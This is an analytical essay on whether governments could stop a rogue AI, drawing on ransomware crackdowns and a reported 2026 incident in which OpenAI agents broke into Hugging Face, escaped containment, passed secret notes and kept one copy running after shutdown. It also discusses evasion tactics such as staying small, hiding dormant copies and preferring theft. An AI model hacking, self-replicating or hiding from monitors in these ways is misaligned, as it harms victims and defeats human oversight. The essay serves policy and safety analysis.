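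A direct comparison with ransomware is misleading because DarkSide and REvil had leaders who hid, while OpenAI has a general counsel, lobbyists and a plan to sell shares to the public. Governments could pressure it with a letter, but they also had reasons to hold back, since the company was cooperating, was economically important and had not meant to attack anyone. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

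Hamza Chaudhry, who leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED he thought that if a foreign state had done the same thing, officials would have called it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and it would eventually have led to an indictment or sanctions. But the main American law against hacking mostly punishes people who knew they had no right to enter a computer. OpenAI's staff did not know what their agents were doing, and a prosecutor cannot charge a model. Hawley asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) suggests that liability could well fall on the company that built the agents, depending partly on its internal controls.

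Notoriety also affected OpenAI differently from DarkSide, a criminal group that announced its closure within a week of becoming famous. In the week after OpenAI's admission, Altman was in Washington to press for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Axios described this as the model that had hacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI said the same day that none of the models it was about to release had been involved. Some observers thought the story helped the company. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that investors read OpenAI's warnings about danger as evidence of how powerful its models are.

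OpenAI eventually paused one stage of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. TechSpot reports that the company announced this after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate unless OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta paused advanced development. These were probably the most burdensome restraints anyone placed on OpenAI over the incident, and the company chose them itself. Political pressure may have contributed, but so may the need to repair a network that OpenAI's own agents had broken into.

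The official response can be read in two ways. The more encouraging reading is that officials acted because the incident was visible. The White House and Congress were paying attention within two days, both parties took part, and by November at least four authorities had subpoenaed the company, even though the incident had injured nobody. A more harmful attack would surely have drawn a stronger response.

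On a less encouraging reading, the attention led to little binding action. In 2021, American companies and agencies cut off some of the Colonial hackers' servers within a day. After the Hugging Face attack, the first known subpoena took more than a month, and it could only make OpenAI answer questions. As of early December, no authority appears to have fined OpenAI over the break-in or ordered it to change how it tests models. Critics have asked for rules to prevent a repeat, but Congress has not passed any.

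The second reading describes the law accurately, but it is a weaker guide to what governments would do in an emergency. By the time any official knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, the attack had been over for a week. Members of Congress proposed the kill switch on the same day OpenAI reported that the models were shut down. An order to stop them would have changed almost nothing, so the lack of one is weak evidence about whether officials would have hesitated during an attack.

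On 29 July, six days after reporting that the family of models had been shut down, OpenAI found and stopped another version that was still running. It had missed this version even though it owned the computers and had strong reasons to be thorough, so the quick shutdown does not prove that an owner can always shut down its AI. The Kill Switch Act would also depend on the owner's cooperation, because it works by ordering a company to act. It would be of little help against an AI running on machines that no company controls.

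## Would a visible rogue AI meet the same response?

OpenAI could switch off the models that attacked Hugging Face because they ran on its own computers. A rogue AI without an owner would have to pay for computers or steal them. It could not take a job or open a bank account in its own name, so much of its income would probably come from theft, fraud or extortion. That would put it in roughly the same position as a ransomware group.

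### Why a criminal AI might have to stay small

The optimistic argument is that an AI that lived by crime would face the same choice as ransomware groups, which is to stay small and quiet or be pursued by governments. Crimes that bring in a lot of money tend to hurt a lot of people, and governments go after groups that hurt enough people. DarkSide gave up its name within a week of becoming famous, REvil collapsed within four months of the Kaseya attack, and Operation Cronos ended LockBit's dominance.

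A rogue AI would also lack the protection that ransomware groups had. Russia tolerated hackers who attacked its rivals and could be useful to its security services. A rogue AI might attack anyone, including the government of the country whose computers it was using, so even states hostile to each other would share an interest in destroying it. Governments would be freer to act too, because they wouldn't have to extradite a program or put it on trial, and a company that found one on its servers could delete it.

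*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies an equation from ecology to rogue AI systems, treating them as a population that gains and loses members. In each period, every system makes one attempt to add more, for example by breaking into a computer and starting another AI there. An attempt succeeds with probability *q* and then adds *κ* systems on average. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members because somebody detects them or they run out of resources. The population grows if *κq* is greater than *μ*.

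Crawley and Tanaka keep *μ* constant, but they mention that larger populations might be easier to detect. The simplest way to include this is to replace *μ* with *μ*₀ + *vN*. Here *N* is the number of AI systems, *μ*₀ is the loss rate of a very small population, and *v* is how much each extra system adds to that rate. Growth then stops at

*N* = (*κq* − *μ*₀) ÷ *v*

If *κq* is 0.3, *μ*₀ is 0.1 and *v* is 0.0001, the population levels off at 2,000. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows how much the argument depends on *v*. The ceiling would be twice as high for an AI that hid twice as well, and there would be no ceiling if growing did not make the AI easier to find.

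Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that AI populations can have a minimum viable size when cooperation makes large populations better at hacking than small ones. Populations below the minimum shrink, and those above it grow. In one of their examples the minimum is about 463, so a takedown that cut a population of 2,000 to 400 would cause the survivors to die out, while one that left 1,000 would only delay the growth. Nobody has shown that any real AI population is near such a minimum. The result also means that developers' tests could mislead them, because a small group of agents may fail to spread in a test when a large group of the same agents would succeed.

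### Which tools would still work

| Tool | What it needs | Use against a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure of cryptocurrency | A wallet that investigators can trace and open | Same as against people |
| Takedown | Servers within the authorities' reach | Stops the copies running there |
| Covert hacking | A way into the target's systems | Possible, though an AI that hacks well may also defend itself well |
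| Release of a decryptor | A stolen key or a flaw in the ransomware | Same as against people |
| Arrest and indictment | A person | Affects only human helpers |
| Reward | An associate willing to inform | Affects only human helpers |
| Sanctions | A person or company that others can refuse to deal with | Affects helpers and suppliers |
| Diplomatic pressure | A government able to act against the target | Depends on governments agreeing about the threat |

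The tools that target money and machines would carry over best to a rogue AI. If an AI had received Colonial's ransom, the FBI could have traced and seized it in the same way, provided investigators could still get the private key. But an AI might leave less money to trace, because it could get computing power without paying for it. Crawley and Tanaka point out that an AI could take over other people's computers to run more AI systems, much as some hackers secretly use them to mine cryptocurrency.

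The tools that work on people would lose most of their effect against a rogue AI. DarkSide, BlackMatter and ALPHV all announced that they were shutting down, and REvil's last leader quit after discovering an intruder in the group's servers. Many of these people feared prison and already had enough money to live on. An AI cannot go to prison, and if it wants money in order to run on more computers, it has no reason to retire. The history of ransomware therefore makes the same pressure look more effective against an AI than it would be, because several groups that seem to have been defeated chose to stop.

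An AI might still need people to pass identity checks, convert stolen money into payments for servers, or repair hardware. Police could arrest those people or pay them to inform on it. An AI that relied on many human helpers would be about as exposed as a ransomware group.

Distrust among criminals has also helped the authorities a lot. Operation Cronos publicised LockBit's lies to its partners and victims, and ALPHV's operators apparently robbed their own affiliate. An AI would have this weakness only if it depended on partners. It could replace affiliates with copies of itself, which would not need a commission. Copies might not always cooperate, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a message board to share what they had learned about security flaws.

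An AI that used ransomware would still need victims to trust it to keep its word after they paid, so it would need a known name, which would draw attention. Stealing money or computing power requires no reputation, so an AI that wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to prefer theft.

### What would replace the safe haven

A rogue AI would need, in place of a safe haven, computers that the authorities could not find or reach, such as rented servers in an uncooperative country or hacked machines whose owners had not noticed.

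*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which AI models were able to break into computers and copy themselves there. It argues that each generation of models brings self-replication closer to working on cheap, widely available hardware, where containment becomes much harder. Once an AI spreads beyond the computers it started on, "there is no single off switch".

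The optimistic argument is probably right that few governments would want to shelter a rogue AI. But a government could shelter one unintentionally if it lacked the skill to find the AI or did not believe a foreign accusation. Another government might hope to use an AI that had so far attacked only its rivals. Russia has sacrificed some cybercriminals and protected others depending on how useful they were, and another state could make the same calculation about an AI, at least for a while.

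### Copies instead of rebrands

When ransomware operators rebrand, they need new servers and a new reputation, and they may have to win back affiliates. A rogue AI could restart from a saved copy with all its skills intact. Large AI models need powerful chips to run at a useful speed, however, so an AI with thousands of saved copies but very few chips could operate only on a small scale.

A rogue AI's saved copies would matter most after the authorities appeared to have won. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containing such an AI from eliminating it. The AI might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices and start again once the authorities restored the networks they had shut down. Lifting the restrictions too early would undo the containment, but keeping them would do enormous harm to everyone else. When REvil restarted from its backups,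 investigators had already compromised them, but they might not be able to do the same to an AI's copies.

Copying could also help investigators. Identical copies have identical weaknesses, so capturing one might teach investigators how to find or disable the others. Emsisoft's knowledge of REvil's software gave it a similar head start after the Kaseya attack. An AI could alter its copies to prevent this, but the altered copies might stop working towards the same goals.

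### An AI that stays quiet

A careful AI might never draw this response. If governments concentrate on criminals who cause visible harm, they limit only the growth they can see.

This is a serious objection because Meurs and colleagues found that the authorities mostly go after ransomware groups with many victims. An AI could exploit this by dividing its crimes among many names and choosing smaller victims, as some hackers did after the crackdown of 2021. If it used a hundred names with 19 victims each, it would have 1,900 victims in total, more than LockBit had named by the end of the study's data.

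One reply is that criminals who avoid attention earn less. If the 85 groups that some analysts counted in 2025 had split that year's ransoms equally, each would have received less than $10 million, whereas DarkSide collected about $90 million in less than a year. The real split was very uneven, but an AI that had to avoid large victims would clearly give up a lot of money. Its many small operations would also share methods and perhaps wallets, so an investigator who connected two of them might soon find the rest.

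Time may also favour the defenders. An AI that grows slowly to avoid notice must stay hidden for longer, which gives companies time to build more capable models and governments more chances to find it.

These replies show that caution has drawbacks, but not that a cautious AI would stay harmless. It might gather computing power in ways that leave no obvious victim. We can't tell from the ransomware cases how common undetected growth is, because every group in them was eventually noticed. The response to ransomware therefore supports much weaker conclusions about rogue actors that stay hidden than about visible ones.

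### An AI that grows faster than governments act

Governments might also notice a rogue AI and still be too slow. REvil's last leader quit on 17 October 2021, 107 days after the Kaseya attack. If an AI doubled in size every 30 days, it would grow about 12-fold in that time:

2^(107 ÷ 30) ≈ 12

If it doubled every 10 days, it would grow about 1,700-fold. Both doubling times are assumptions, since nobody has measured how fast a rogue AI would grow in the real world. Other delays from the ransomware cases and the OpenAI incident give very different results:

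| Delay | What took that long | Growth if size doubles every 30 days | Growth if size doubles every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Cutting off some of the Colonial hackers' servers | 1.02-fold | 1.07-fold |
| 9 days | Tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's models | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 107 days | From the Kaseya attack to the end of REvil's October comeback | 12-fold | 1,700-fold |
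| 197 days | Average time from a group's first named victim to the takedown of its leak site | 95-fold | 850,000-fold |

If the authorities act within days, even the faster growth rate makes little difference. If they need several months, it may decide the outcome.

The largest figures are unrealistic because an AI would run out of computers it could take over. Ten AI systems that multiplied 850,000-fold would become 8.5 million, which would need an enormous number of chips. Many of the most powerful chips are in data centres whose owners watch their electricity use and customers' bills. Rapid growth would therefore be hard to hide, and the AI would lose much of the secrecy that protected it from the government response.

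REvil's 107 days are also an imperfect measure of how fast governments can move. The group was offline for much of that time, and investigators with access to its servers held back partly to protect a planned operation. They would have much less reason to wait if they faced an AI that doubled every ten days. But breaking into REvil's servers required skilled preparation, and governments would have less time to prepare against an AI they had never seen.

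### If the AI has already spread

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might react at a late stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Some were current or former officials, and many were researchers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water systems and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

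The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought doing both would be very difficult. A few measures made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

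Ransomware groups identify themselves when they attack, so governments usually know whom to respond to. A rogue AI might stay anonymous, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, so a very visible attack could lead a government to act forcefully against the wrong target.

In all four runs, the players wanted to attack the rogue AI once they knew about it, which supports the idea that visible harm would provoke governments. But they did not know how. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down infected machines and had no adequate plan, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing for such a crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible after the AI had spread so widely. The organisers had written that spread into the story, so the exercise is better evidence of how officials think than of how a real AI would behave.

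Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three responses that the United States might attempt at that stage, alone and at short notice. It assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe.

The most destructive response would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and windowless metal walls could reduce it tenfold, so many data centres might survive. The attack could cripple the electricity supply that people need to fight back,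 and other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. If the government shut down those servers, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The government could instead attack the system that directs traffic between networks, but it would need control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of which are probably abroad. Physically disconnecting everything is unrealistic because there are more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt down the remaining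 copies without the internet.

The remaining option is to fight the rogue AI with specialised AI. One type would spread through computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. The other, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue AI and delete it. This AI might have an important advantage, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power piece by piece. But the restrictions that kept it under human control might also make it weaker than its target. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the alternatives but highly speculative.

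The study leaves out local measures, which may be the most useful. Vermeer thinks that if the authorities know which machines an AI is using, cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region would be better than setting off nuclear weapons. The bleak conclusions of both RAND studies apply to an AI that has already escaped such targeted measures.

Researchers disagree about how much intelligence alone could help such an AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligent AI would remain subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Gruetzemacher builds on this and suggests designing critical systems around limits no AI can get past, for example by building power plants that people can shut down by hand. A rogue AI would then have to use methods that are more likely to be detected, such as persuading people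 to help it.

### If the AI still depends on known machines

An AI that has only just escaped should be much easier to stop. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which an AI has escaped its developer but still needs particular computers and networks that the authorities can identify. A takedown then could work about as well as it did against the Colonial hackers' servers in the United States.

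Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly drastic measures. In the mildest, companies or officials isolate individual systems, up to a whole data centre. In the intermediate ones, they shut down groups of data centres or parts of the network. In the most extreme, they switch off power and industrial production, and accept catastrophic damage because the alternative looks worse. The intermediate measures depend on the AI running on infrastructure the authorities can reach. A capable AI might already have moved to consumer devices, in which case those measures could do great harm to everyone else without stopping it.

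Detection also works best while the AI depends on other people's hardware. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of evidence that outside investigators might use to find an AI operating beyond human control. They consider traffic to a few cloud companies the most reliable place to look, because the most capable AI systems need those companies' computers. As an AI moves from the cloud to local machines, outsiders can see less of what it does.

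Even in the cloud, public information alone could not reveal a loss of control in real time. Cloud companies see much of the useful evidence, but they are generally not the organisations looking for rogue AI. Ransomware researchers are better placed, since anyone can count the victims named on a leak site. Bollinger and colleagues published their findings less than three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, in which the victim's own monitoring detected the intruder first.

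Control over chips could give governments a more direct way to respond. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines what a coordinated halt would require. All five plans it compares depend on substantial control over AI chips, for example by tracking shipments or monitoring data centres. Governments could start tracking shipments now, but secure chips that report their own location are far from ready. So are good ways of monitoring consumer computers, which would matter if powerful models had spread to them. One plan assumes that leaders will act only after AI has done substantial harm, as we would expect if there is a visibility threshold. That plan could work only if somebody had prepared the necessary controls in advance.

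Some companies are preparing to shut down rogue AI faster on their own computers. Under a system OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack, staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must pause its work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic's monitoring system had mixed results in ten tests on 40 simulated attacks. It missed the same 20 attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Axios also describes a proposal for chips that would not run without valid authorisation, which could deprive a rogue AI of computing power even on hardware its developer did not own. The proposal would need the cooperation of every country that makes or uses advanced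 chips, and it would not cover chips already in use.

### Deciding that it is an emergency

Governments could have the right tools and still use them too late. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) finds no clear threshold for when an AI escaping human control should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Officials who wait for unmistakable public harm before acting may therefore lose their best options.

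A warning scale from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, might help. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It proposes watching for seven kinds of behaviour, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without authorisation. The warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of these behaviours, to 5, where controls no longer work and few ways of containing the AI remain. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, evidence of deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

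An agreed scale could prompt action before the public became alarmed, but real incidents may not fit it. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research or controlled tests, while the higher levels mostly concern AI in ordinary use. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and harmed an outside company. Officials would rate it much lower if they focused on where it started rather than on what it did.

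Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also expect loss of control to develop gradually. Unlike the Colonial Pipeline attack, a gradual loss of control might involve many minor incidents, none of which would make a president feel compelled to act.
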